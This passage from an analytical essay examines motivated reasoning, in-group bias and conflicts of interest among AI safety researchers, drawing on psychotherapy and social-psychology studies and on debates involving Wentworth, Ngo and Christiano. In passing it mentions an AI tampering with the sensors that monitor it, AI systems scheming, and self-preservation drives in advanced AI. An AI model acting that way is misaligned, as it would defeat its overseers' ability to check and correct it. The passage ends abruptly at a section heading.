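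Another problem with inferring allegiance from published papers is that researchers often write the introduction after seeing the results, so their enthusiasm may be a consequence of success. Maddox and Berle describe a 1985 attempt to check this by comparing authors' current papers with their earlier ones. Allegiances had not changed significantly, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem in later trials.

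A researcher's allegiance to a therapy could affect a trial's outcome through ordinary decisions, such as choosing a weak treatment for comparison or giving better training to the therapists who deliver the favoured one. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD, found a stronger link between allegiance and outcome in trials with poorer methods, which supports this explanation.

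*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in 240 trials, most of which compared a therapy with something like a waiting list or usual care. The odds ratio measuring how much better patients did with the therapy was 1.31 times as large in trials with an allegiant researcher (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). When the researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, the figure was 2.39. It was 0.99, or no effect, in trials where someone checked that therapists were delivering the treatment as intended, and 1.54 in trials without that check. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap, so checking may reduce the effect, but this is not certain. Allegiance also had no clear effect in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy,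 and in 12 of the 30 sets of trials the allegiant researchers got the less favourable results.

Maddox and Berle found no significant effect of researcher allegiance in trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for PTSD. In the 17 trials that compared it with another active treatment, its advantage was 0.07 larger for each additional point of allegiance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.19). They concluded that there was no evidence of bias in this literature, but the result can't exclude an effect large enough to matter. The average advantage was only 0.25, and a three-point gap in allegiance would add 0.21 at the estimated rate. Most of the trials also had little allegiance to detect, with an average gap of less than one point.

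Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011) tested allegiance bias more directly in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*. They favoured different treatments for binge eating disorder and ran one trial together at several sites. The treatments' relative success did not differ between the sites. Allegiance probably distorts psychotherapy research on average, but the effect is moderate and good methods may remove much of it.

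### The immigration experiment

An experiment on data analysis isolated researchers' own decisions better than a trial does, because a trial involves many people besides the researcher who designed it. In the experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, they said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models in total, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

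The project's organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. One of them, Nate Breznau, later reached a different conclusion with the economist George Borjas, who had noticed a correlation in the public data, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) argues that the original analysis hid the effect of ideology by adjusting for the choice of statistical model. If researchers' politics influence which model they choose, comparing only those who chose similar models removes the effect being studied.

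Without that adjustment, teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams opposed to it. The difference was 0.085 on the scale the study used, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. Five decisions, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigrants already in a country or new arrivals, accounted for 68% of this difference. Other participants reviewed the models without seeing the results and gave the moderate teams' models the highest scores.

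Borjas and Breznau acknowledged limits to their evidence. Only nine teams opposed immigration, nobody had assigned the researchers' opinions at random, and the original project was not designed to test for ideological bias. They also had no record of how each team arrived at its models. A team might have tried many and picked the one it liked, or stopped looking once it had an appealing result. Stopping early would fit Kunda's account well, because it requires no dishonesty, just less curiosity about what else the data might show.

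Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They mainly objected to how Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for academic discipline, which was to compare teams with others that had a similar mix of sociologists, political scientists and so on. Four teams were alone in their categories, so they had no comparison and couldn't influence the estimate. This in effect excluded their 80 results, which contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the original project's outcome measure and weighting.

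The choice of adjustments matters because the unadjusted averages hardly differed, at 0.014 for the teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for those that opposed it. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88%, using a looser threshold for significance. Running more versions of an analysis doesn't help much if they all share a disputed assumption.

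Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was false and that they saw no reason to correct their conclusions. In a version dated June 2026, which lists the authors as Breznau and Borjas, they also noted that Auspurg and Brüderl had checked more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, and suggested that Auspurg and Brüderl's own work might be biased. That is possible, but people who check others' studies may also choose ones that already look doubtful, in which case the failures would be a selection effect.

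The experiment is at best weak evidence that ideology biases findings. Borjas noticed the pattern after the data were public, and the result depends heavily on how one treats four teams. With so few teams opposed to immigration, the reanalysis can't rule out a moderate bias either. But nobody disputes that competent researchers reached very different answers from the same data, so they had enough freedom in their analysis for their wishes to influence their answers.

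### Judging agendas without an outcome

Kunda thought that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. If so, AI safety researchers who rate a rival agenda should have more room for bias than therapists who test a treatment they are committed to. Patients' symptoms limit what the therapists' trial can show, but a theorist has no comparable measurement to check whether experiments on current models are worth 0.4 or 0.04.

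Expertise may not protect researchers much from motivated reasoning, because it gives them more material for justifying their conclusions. Several experiments have found that people rate someone as more likable when they expect to interact with them. One experiment did not find this effect. The men in it expected to date a woman but had learned little about her beyond trivial preferences, such as her taste in food, and Kunda suggested that this was too little to build a favourable case from. Researchers who have argued about alignment for years know enough to build a case for whichever conclusion they prefer.

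Peer review is more like rating an agenda than a trial is, because reviewers judge other people's work. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that one reported that the activists had higher well-being than other students, and the other reported that they had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the version with the happier activists significantly higher. The conclusion affected their opinion of the work, but they may have found that version more believable as well as liking what it said.

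The correlation of .262 from psychotherapy can give a rough sense of scale, although it describes trial results and doesn't measure bias in anyone's opinion of a rival agenda. Suppose the weights people give an agenda have a standard deviation of 0.2, and commitment to a rival agenda lowers them with the same strength of correlation. Someone whose commitment is one standard deviation above average would then give a weight about 0.05 lower than the average rater.

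A shift of that size would turn 0.5 into 0.45, which makes little difference to a funder. It would also turn 0.1 into 0.05, a change that made the next person on the hard problem 31% more valuable in the invented field of 1,000 people. But a shift that small couldn't explain why one camp gives a weight near zero to work that another rates at 0.5. A gap that large would take a much stronger bias than the one in psychotherapy, or a real disagreement about what the work can achieve.

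## Loyalty to one's own group

Loyalty to their own group could also lower researchers' opinions of rival work. In-group bias means judging the members and work of one's own group more favourably than the evidence warrants. People can have this bias even when they have no money or promotion to gain, because they may simply want their own side to be right.

Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, explained loyalty to one's own group through self-esteem. People base part of their self-image on their groups, so they want those groups to compare well with others, and a low opinion of another group helps as much as a high opinion of their own. A theorist may be proud to be one of the few who face the real problem, and an empirical researcher may be proud to be among those who get results. Either could find it painful to admit that the other camp is doing more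 good.

Tajfel and Turner defined in-group bias more loosely, as any tendency to favour one's own group. A camp that rated its own work highly because the work was better would count as biased under that definition. To show that people favour their group more than the evidence warrants, an experimenter needs groups that don't differ in any relevant way.

### The minimal-group experiments

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to find how little it takes to make people favour a group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how Tajfel and his colleagues asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each participant privately which group their answers had put them in, though they had actually assigned the groups at random.

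Each participant next divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each person's code number and group. Participants could not give money to themselves, so they earned nothing by favouring their own group. The groups had no history of hostility, and the participants did not interact.

The participants favoured their own group anyway. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues found that the clearest influence on their choices was a wish to make the difference between the groups as large as possible, even when this left their own group with less. To use invented amounts, someone with this wish would rather give 7 to a member of their own group and 1 to an outsider than give 12 to the member and 11 to the outsider. Fairness also affected the participants' choices.

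One objection is that people may favour those who share their taste in art rather than their group, but participants in a later experiment still discriminated when they knew the groups were random. Another objection is that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis when asked afterwards, and that some of those hadn't acted on it. They also asked why a mere hint about groups should make people compete, when they could have shared the money fairly or taken as much as possible from the experimenters.

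Psychologists have also disputed whether group labels alone are enough to produce favouritism. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, describe the main alternative, that people favour their group because they expect its members to return the favour. If that is right, the participants were acting out of self-interest after all, though the benefit they expected was imaginary.

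Turner also ran an experiment in which people rated work, which is closer to judging research than handing out money is. Groups of three students discussed an issue, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rated their own group's work and another group's. Arts students, who believed verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own group more than science students did. If researchers are similar, theorists should be most biased about conceptual depth and empirical researchers about experimental skill. However, the students were rating work they had done themselves, so vanity could explain some of the bias.

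### How strong the bias is

Fischer and Derham (2016), in *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, combined 269 samples with 21,266 participants from 18 societies. The average bias was 0.369 (95% confidence interval 0.327 to 0.410) on a transformed correlation scale, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about .35. The average was 0.46 for the United States and 0.23 for the United Kingdom.

We can roughly estimate the effect on quality weights as we did for researcher allegiance. If the weights again have a standard deviation of 0.2, and loyalty produces a correlation of .35 between a work's weight and whether it comes from the rater's own camp, work from that camp would get about 0.15 more than equally good work from elsewhere. A bias of that size could lower a weight from 0.5 to 0.35, or from 0.15 to 0, but it could not by itself lower one from 0.5 to 0.

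The estimate is crude because Fischer and Derham averaged over ratings, gifts of money and recognition tests, and over real and artificial groups. They also left out experimental conditions meant to reduce the bias. Real groups showed slightly more bias than artificial ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI safety camps differ from minimal groups in ways that probably matter, since researchers choose their camps and many build a career and a circle of friends there. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviews 84 experiments and finds that discrimination tends to increase when people choose their group, identify with it more strongly, or are prompted to think about loyalty or competition. One experiment found that thinking about equality reduces it. But the review scores each experiment only on whether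 a factor increased discrimination, so it shows how consistent the findings are but not how large the increases were. It also cites evidence that some people don't discriminate at all.

A researcher who sincerely wants to save the world could still favour their own group. *Minimal Group Effect* describes a 2025 experiment in 20 countries that found favouritism in every one. According to *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, participants who were generous by disposition discriminated more between the groups than selfish participants did, though this pattern reversed in some countries. Perhaps selfish people give so little to anyone that they have less room to discriminate.

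### Agreement without bias

Researchers in the same camp often agree about which work is worthless. In-group bias could produce that agreement, but so could shared information or people choosing camps whose views they already share.

People who work together read the same papers and hear the same arguments. If theorists have all studied a strong argument that current methods will fail, and few outsiders have, the theorists will agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. They could all be reasoning perfectly well. Their agreement is still less impressive than it looks, because they may all have inherited the same mistake. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of

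n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. Twenty researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 20/10.5, or 1.9, independent ones. A camp's unanimous dismissal of an agenda may deserve little more weight than two strangers' opinions, even if nobody in the camp is biased.

People also join camps because they already agree with them, which was enough by itself to divide the newcomers in the earlier example.

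Tajfel's experiments rule out shared views and shared information as explanations for favoring one's own group, because people were assigned to groups at random and the group labels carried no useful information. AI safety researchers are not randomly assigned to camps, so either explanation could apply to them. If shared information explains a low rating, the rating should change when the rater learns what the other camp knows. In-group bias would make the rating depend on who did the work, even when the work was the same.

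### Wentworth's essay

In December 2024, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most AI safety researchers work on what is easy and not on what might determine whether humanity survives. He compared them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Soares had already counted Wentworth's research on natural abstractions as an attempt on the real problem.

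Wentworth assumed this claim was true. He linked to other posts that argued for it, and said answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He wrote about why the field had ended up like this, which meant speculating about how a lot of people were fooling themselves. He admitted that this was very unfair to them and apologised twice. He also told them they were not the intended audience, and compared his attitude to telling a child "quiet please, the grownups are talking".

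His main explanation was a selection effect, which he illustrated with two imaginary newcomers to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob's progress on something is easy to see, but whether it will help humanity survive is very hard to measure, so the field gradually fills up with people like him.

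Selection can favour easy problems even if no researcher is biased. Wentworth acknowledged that these problems could turn out to be the right ones, since selection would favour them whether or not they are. The same reasoning applies to his own camp. If theorists who lose faith in theory leave and the confident ones stay, those who remain will agree that theory is promising whether or not it is.

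Wentworth thought selection was only part of the explanation, because even newcomers tend to drift towards easy problems. A third imaginary researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to start, and flinches away within seconds. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as that an easier version of the problem is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. If someone talks her out of it, she finds another.

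This second explanation does accuse people of motivated reasoning, and the evidence for it is thin. Wentworth relied mostly on his own impressions of researchers. He also mentioned a workshop where people tried to solve puzzle-game levels on the first attempt and apparently assumed the difficulty away in the same way. But someone would give the same justifications as Carol if they had thought about the hard problem and honestly concluded that it was best to start with an easier one.

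One commenter doubted that researchers flinch like this, since the field rewards people who point out important new difficulties. Another replied that they certainly do, and that five years earlier some had openly said the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat and have friends. If so, those people were making a deliberate choice, not deceiving themselves.

Wentworth blamed the field's recruitment. He thought university effective altruism clubs had brought in fairly typical science and engineering students, who lacked the skill to find a way into the hardest problems. He wanted people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, though not necessarily the degree, which he didn't have himself. He cited the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a group who could see ways to attack the core problems, and added that some non-theorists could too. He thought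 such recruits should form a mostly separate community, because the existing field would reward them for the wrong things.

A theorist who praises a theory conference, dismisses most other work and wants the people he favours to keep their distance from everyone else is behaving roughly as we would expect from someone with in-group bias. But we would expect the same from an unbiased person who had concluded that very few people understood the problem, since that person would seek out those few and want to protect them from bad incentives. We can't tell from the essay which description fits, because Wentworth deliberately left out the arguments about the research itself.

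### Dissent from the favoured group

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but did not want the conference drawn into an "alignment culture war". He shared some of Wentworth's concerns about the field and thought theoretical research was neglected and potentially crucial, but he considered the blanket dismissal silly, unfair and uninformed.

He valued some mainstream work. He found sparse autoencoders exciting (they break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily) and thought research on debate and delegated oversight was vitally important. He wrote that alarming demonstrations of AI misbehaviour weren't deep science but probably influenced policy far more than long conceptual essays did. He acknowledged that theory might arrive too late or fail altogether while more practical methods worked, and he expected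 any success to come through contact with practical work. He also worried that antagonising other researchers would make it harder to win support for theory.

Some of the replies partly defended Wentworth. One commenter agreed that mainstream research was valuable but thought that an extra researcher would now do much more good in theoretical research, because so few people worked on it. This commenter disliked needless antagonism but saw some value in harsh truths. Another objected to the word "uninformed", because Wentworth's choice not to argue for his claim didn't mean that he had no argument. A third said that, judging from many conversations and from what people chose to work on, most alignment researchers didn't understand the problems that would defeat their plans. This commenter didn't believe Gietelink Oldenziel's claim that people in these fields understood the problem very well.

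One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, who considered the goals of agent foundations essential, blamed part of the trouble on theorists themselves. The commenter wrote that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed.

This disagreement is evidence against the simplest explanation based on loyalty, that theorists dismiss other work because they are theorists. Gietelink Oldenziel belonged to the group that Wentworth had praised and could have accepted the praise. His good opinion of debate and interpretability is also more informative than the same opinion from someone who works on them, because loyalty to theory would have inclined him against them.

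This doesn't show that Wentworth was biased or wrong, since the two may have weighed the same evidence differently. Gietelink Oldenziel may also have seen the whole alignment field as his group, in which case loyalty would have made him kinder to mainstream work. He gave a practical reason for avoiding a fight, but he may also have believed what he said.

The critics of the essay could be partial too. One estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem, and that researchers they didn't know were probably substantially worse. They singled out organisations they were socially close to. In-group bias would produce this pattern, but the critic also knew more about their friends' work and may have made friends with people whose work they already admired. They also argued that these researchers were clever, cared about the problem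 and would want to know if their work was obviously useless.

### Separation between groups

Groups that rarely meet have more opportunity to misjudge each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their views on AI safety and how well they knew its vocabulary. One term was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is.

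Field reports in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but the detailed results are less extreme. In those results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than the others about some standard machine learning concepts.

Experts who knew the safety terms better were somewhat less likely to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, for example, had a correlation of −.23 with that view. Field suggested that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which would make it a difference in information rather than a bias. But the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave participants a short article to read, their opinions barely changed.

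Respondents may also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The sample was also small. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and around ten of the participants were safety researchers. Field compared safety researchers with other AI experts, so the results provide little evidence about how theorists and empirical researchers within AI safety see each other.

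The safety field's habits help isolate it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes researchers who publish on their own forums, work in a few neighbouring offices and often live with or date one another. Transformer discloses that its main funder also pays for much of the field's research. A researcher can join the Alignment Forum only by earning the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods.

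Outsiders contributed to the separation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Academic publishing also has practical drawbacks. Peer review is slow and often poor, and the head of one safety organisation said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

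Only the last of these reasons suggests a preference for one's own group, and even that could be a fair judgment about who has useful things to say. Transformer also quotes a paper warning that the researchers who report scheming by AI systems belong to a small, tight-knit community and so risk groupthink. That risk is a good reason to check their results carefully, but it isn't evidence that any particular result is wrong.

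Krueger also objected in 2023 to headcounts of people doing "direct" work on alignment, because he thought they foster an us-versus-them outlook. His objection was to their effect, not their accuracy. The minimal-group experiments make this effect plausible, since reminding people of their group tends to increase discrimination and readers can tell from a headcount which side of the line they are on. But nobody seems to have tested whether reading one changes how researchers rate each other's work. Nguyen and Barnett left themselves off their own list, so people can draw this kind of line without being loyal to those inside it.

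## What researchers gain from a low view of rival work

A researcher with no loyalty to any camp could still want rival work to look useless if their income or reputation depends on that. A person's interest in a judgment is what they stand to gain or lose if others accept it, such as money, a career, standing or a sense of purpose. Having an interest gives someone a motive for wishful thinking but doesn't show that they gave in to it.

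### Interests on both sides

Independent researchers often live on grants, and a funder who thinks little of everyone else's work on a problem sees more value in paying for another person to work on it. A theorist applying for a grant therefore gains if the funder has a low opinion of the work done at AI companies.

Safety researchers at those companies earn a salary and often own equity. They can keep both with a clear conscience if their work is enough to make the company's products safe. Otherwise, they may have to consider leaving or supporting a halt that would cost them a great deal. The sums can be large. One commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on the history of alignment research, thought they could probably earn ten times as much in a job making AI more capable.

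Equity can also make criticism expensive. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity and to release people from these terms, although *OpenAI fallout* raised the possibility that some former staff never got the message. We can't infer much about what former employees thought from their silence before then.

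Researchers would also rather hear that the problem needs skills they already have. Someone who has spent years learning to train large models has little to offer a programme of pure mathematics, and a specialist in decision theory may struggle to get hired at a company. Even when no money is at stake, people like to think that the work they enjoy is the work that matters. The longer they have done it, the more painful it would be to conclude that they had wasted those years.

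A researcher's standing depends on whose respect they want. A commenter on Ngo's essay complained that people from AI companies get more respect and speaking invitations than theorists such as Scott Garrabrant. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that in his circle working at an AI company badly hurts a person's reputation, especially if the job is in capabilities (making AI systems able to do more). He said he was much more likely to invite Garrabrant to an event. Another commenter thought each was right about a different social group.

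The table shows which conclusions would be convenient for two kinds of researcher.

| Interest | Independent theorist | Safety researcher at a company |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Company work adds little, so theory is neglected | Little at stake |
| Salary and equity | Little at stake | Company work is enough, so nobody has to leave or stop |
| Skills | The problem needs mathematics | The problem needs experiments on large models |
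| Standing | Refusing a company job shows integrity | Working on real systems shows competence |
| Enjoyment | Conceptual puzzles come first | Building and testing come first |
| Past years | Turning down the money was worth it | Joining the company did some good |

People who campaign for a halt benefit if both kinds of research fall short. But none of these groups benefits from the most extreme version of its own view. A company has no reason to pay for a safety team if everyone thinks the problem is solved, and nobody will fund a theorist whose problem looks hopeless.

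Everyone also has an interest in surviving, which should favour accuracy, but this may only weakly influence any one person's choices. Suppose a researcher thinks that taking a company job would pay them an extra $1 million and raise the risk of catastrophe by one in a million. Even if they value their own life at $10 million, the added risk to themselves costs them only $10. Fear of death may affect people more than this calculation suggests, but the money is certain and the risk is mostly beyond their control.

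### Ngo's history of the AI companies

The most detailed accusation that such interests distorted alignment research is Ngo's August 2026 essay. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He now favours agent foundations, and he wrote the essay as part of a series meant partly to persuade talented people to do more foundational research. He is therefore another critic seeking recruits for an agenda that becomes more attractive if mainstream research looks worse.

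Ngo criticizes what he calls pragmatic alignment. He uses the term for people who justified their work by its expected effect on the future of AI, accepted similar justifications from others, and almost never objected when someone misused them. The alignment community had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo argues that its members at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic instead did a great deal to build the modern chatbot.

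Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei all worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. RLHF led to InstructGPT, a language model that was better at following instructions. Amodei also led the effort to scale up GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he said in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

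Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presented the work as improving alignment. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment, and Ngo points out that the company had to build the assistant before it had anything to align.

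Ngo recalls John Schulman arguing that WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, was an alignment project because models that can look things up will be more honest. Several alignment researchers worked on it, and someone on the team at about that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI partly confirmed this account, but remembered telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad, so working at the company didn't lead everyone to believe it.

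All this is good evidence that alignment researchers made AI more capable, but much weaker evidence that they did so because it served their interests. Ngo infers that motive mainly from how convenient their arguments were. One argument was that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements, leaving slower progress for later, when AI was more dangerous. Ngo observed that people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever input they favoured, and assumed that some other input would be the bottleneck. But no bottleneck is left if safety researchers find reasons to speed up every input.

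People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route than reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to language models, which Ngo considers significant evidence that the argument was insincere.

Both arguments could have been honest. A commenter replied that the first is about how quickly AI improves once it reaches a given level, not about when it gets there. If AI becomes dangerous sooner, less hardware will be available to speed up further improvement. On the second, a person could fear agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning and still think a little reinforcement learning is safe for a model that has already learned from human writing.

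Ngo's most direct evidence about motives is his own experience. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the community's failure to challenge AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He expects that most people who joined earlier cared less about prestige than he did, but that similar emotions distorted their reasoning. He may be right, but he is generalising from his own case.

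A correction to the essay shows how unreliable these inferences can be. Ngo originally wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. Commenters replied that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months and that, according to a well-placed source, Amodei had opposed releasing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, explaining that he had based it on Amodei's leading the work and being the paper's senior author.

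### Replies to Ngo

One commenter, Lukas, said Ngo could prove widespread rationalization by showing either that any clear-eyed accounting would have found that the downsides outweighed the benefits, or that the arguments were too bad or inconsistent to be a real attempt at the truth. Ngo admitted he couldn't show the first, because it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. He wanted the community to treat arguments that rely on such counterfactuals as rationalization by default, unless the person making them had shown a lot of integrity.

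That rule would be hard for everyone to meet. A theorist who says that agent foundations will eventually prove useful is also relying on a prediction that nobody can check. One critic objected that such a strict norm would rule out too many promising plans.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, wrote that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. He accepted that many of Ngo's examples had made AI more valuable commercially, but thought Ngo had assumed, without showing, that the benefits were almost zero. Marks thinks current models could do much more damage than they do, and that they mostly refrain. They also write out their reasoning in language that people can monitor. He believes safety research contributed to this fairly good situation, while Ngo attributes most of it to luck.

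Marks and Ngo also had low opinions of each other's preferred research, and each opinion was convenient for the person who held it. Marks thought that Ngo undervalued progress that other people can verify and was likely to fall for intellectual fads. Ngo thought that people learn very little from research that mainly tests whether a technique works.

But Marks also gave advice that doesn't suit his employer. He thought that speeding up one's favourite AI company was very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and recommended several outside organisations as well as company safety teams. He thought some researchers on those teams should plausibly leave, and warned job-seekers that company staff may exaggerate how much good a new hire would do.

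Another commenter thought honest disagreement explained more than motivated reasoning did. People who expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making those systems more capable, whether or not they own equity. Similarly, *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* objects to Ngo's idea that activist movements have a special tendency to achieve the opposite of what they want, and argues that ordinary mistakes explain most of these cases.

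Someone else made the same charge against Ngo, whose contrarian essays had won him upvotes and respect. Ngo acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifice after gaining money and prestige at OpenAI, and agreed that this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice.

### Christiano's defence of his work

Christiano had answered some of these criticisms three years earlier in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, and therefore had little interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He wanted to show that the basic method worked, so that people could study how it fails and build better methods, such as debate, on top of it. He also said that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, which is close to one of Ngo's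 complaints.

On the downsides, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He thought the work had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Habryka strongly disagreed, estimating that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

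Christiano replied that ChatGPT's success had more to do with its conversational design, its ease of use and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also said that Schulman's team would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway.

Ngo found this defence suspicious because it left out an OpenAI result. Human raters had reportedly preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of a model with 175 billion that had only imitated good examples. The evaluator Beth Barnes thought this comparison probably exaggerated RLHF's benefit, since the smaller model had trained on raters' preferences. Ngo later conceded that this could greatly reduce the apparent effect, but still thought Christiano should have discussed the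 result.

Ngo also moved slightly towards Christiano's side after another commenter showed him that Yudkowsky, a critic of the companies, had praised a follow-up paper for measuring how the method breaks down when developers push it too far. Ngo said this made him somewhat more inclined to see the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

Christiano's career doesn't fit easily with a theory based on money and prestige, because he left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theoretical research. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, also left OpenAI to work on theory at ARC. When a commenter raised this, Ngo replied that people have less to gain from an AI company after a few years there, so leaving wasn't very inconsistent with his view. But if both joining and leaving fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it.

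In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he said that he owned no OpenAI equity and had owned none when he joined the US standards agency NIST. This doesn't establish whether he owned any in January 2023, when he published his defence. He also confirmed that he had signed the standard exit agreement, which he had not addressed publicly before, but he disputed one commenter's account of what it meant.

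Ngo was disappointed by the appointment. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with low integrity. He resigned from the online workspace of Constellation, a research centre where he thought Christiano's ideas were very influential.

Yet Christiano's statement was critical of his new colleagues. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government job he would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. This limits the decisions his new position can affect, though it could still influence his opinions.

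### Dickens on machine learning researchers

In 2025, Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, noted that many people in AI safety, and some grant-makers, work or used to work at AI companies and could profit from faster progress. He argued that money isn't the only conflict of interest, because many safety researchers trained in machine learning, enjoy it, and often conclude that machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause in AI development would take that work away, so Dickens wondered whether researchers who oppose one are motivated by ethics or by their careers.

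A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that these conflicts seemed real but that Dickens was confusing disagreements about facts with a lack of concern. The researcher knew many people at AI companies who had entered the field because of the risks and often worried that their work didn't focus enough on those risks. The researcher argued that these people could have found enjoyable machine learning work in plenty of other places if that was all they wanted.

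This is a good reply to the claim that researchers don't care, but someone could choose AI safety for moral reasons and then choose experiments over policy because experiments are more fun. Dickens distinguished between people who only pretend to care, people who care but rationalize what they want to do, and people who care and make honest mistakes. He thought it was hard to tell rationalization from an honest mistake, even in oneself.

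One could just as reasonably ask why people who enjoy mathematics so often conclude that alignment needs more of it. In both cases, people may have learned the subject because they already thought it was important.

### How selection could look like self-interest

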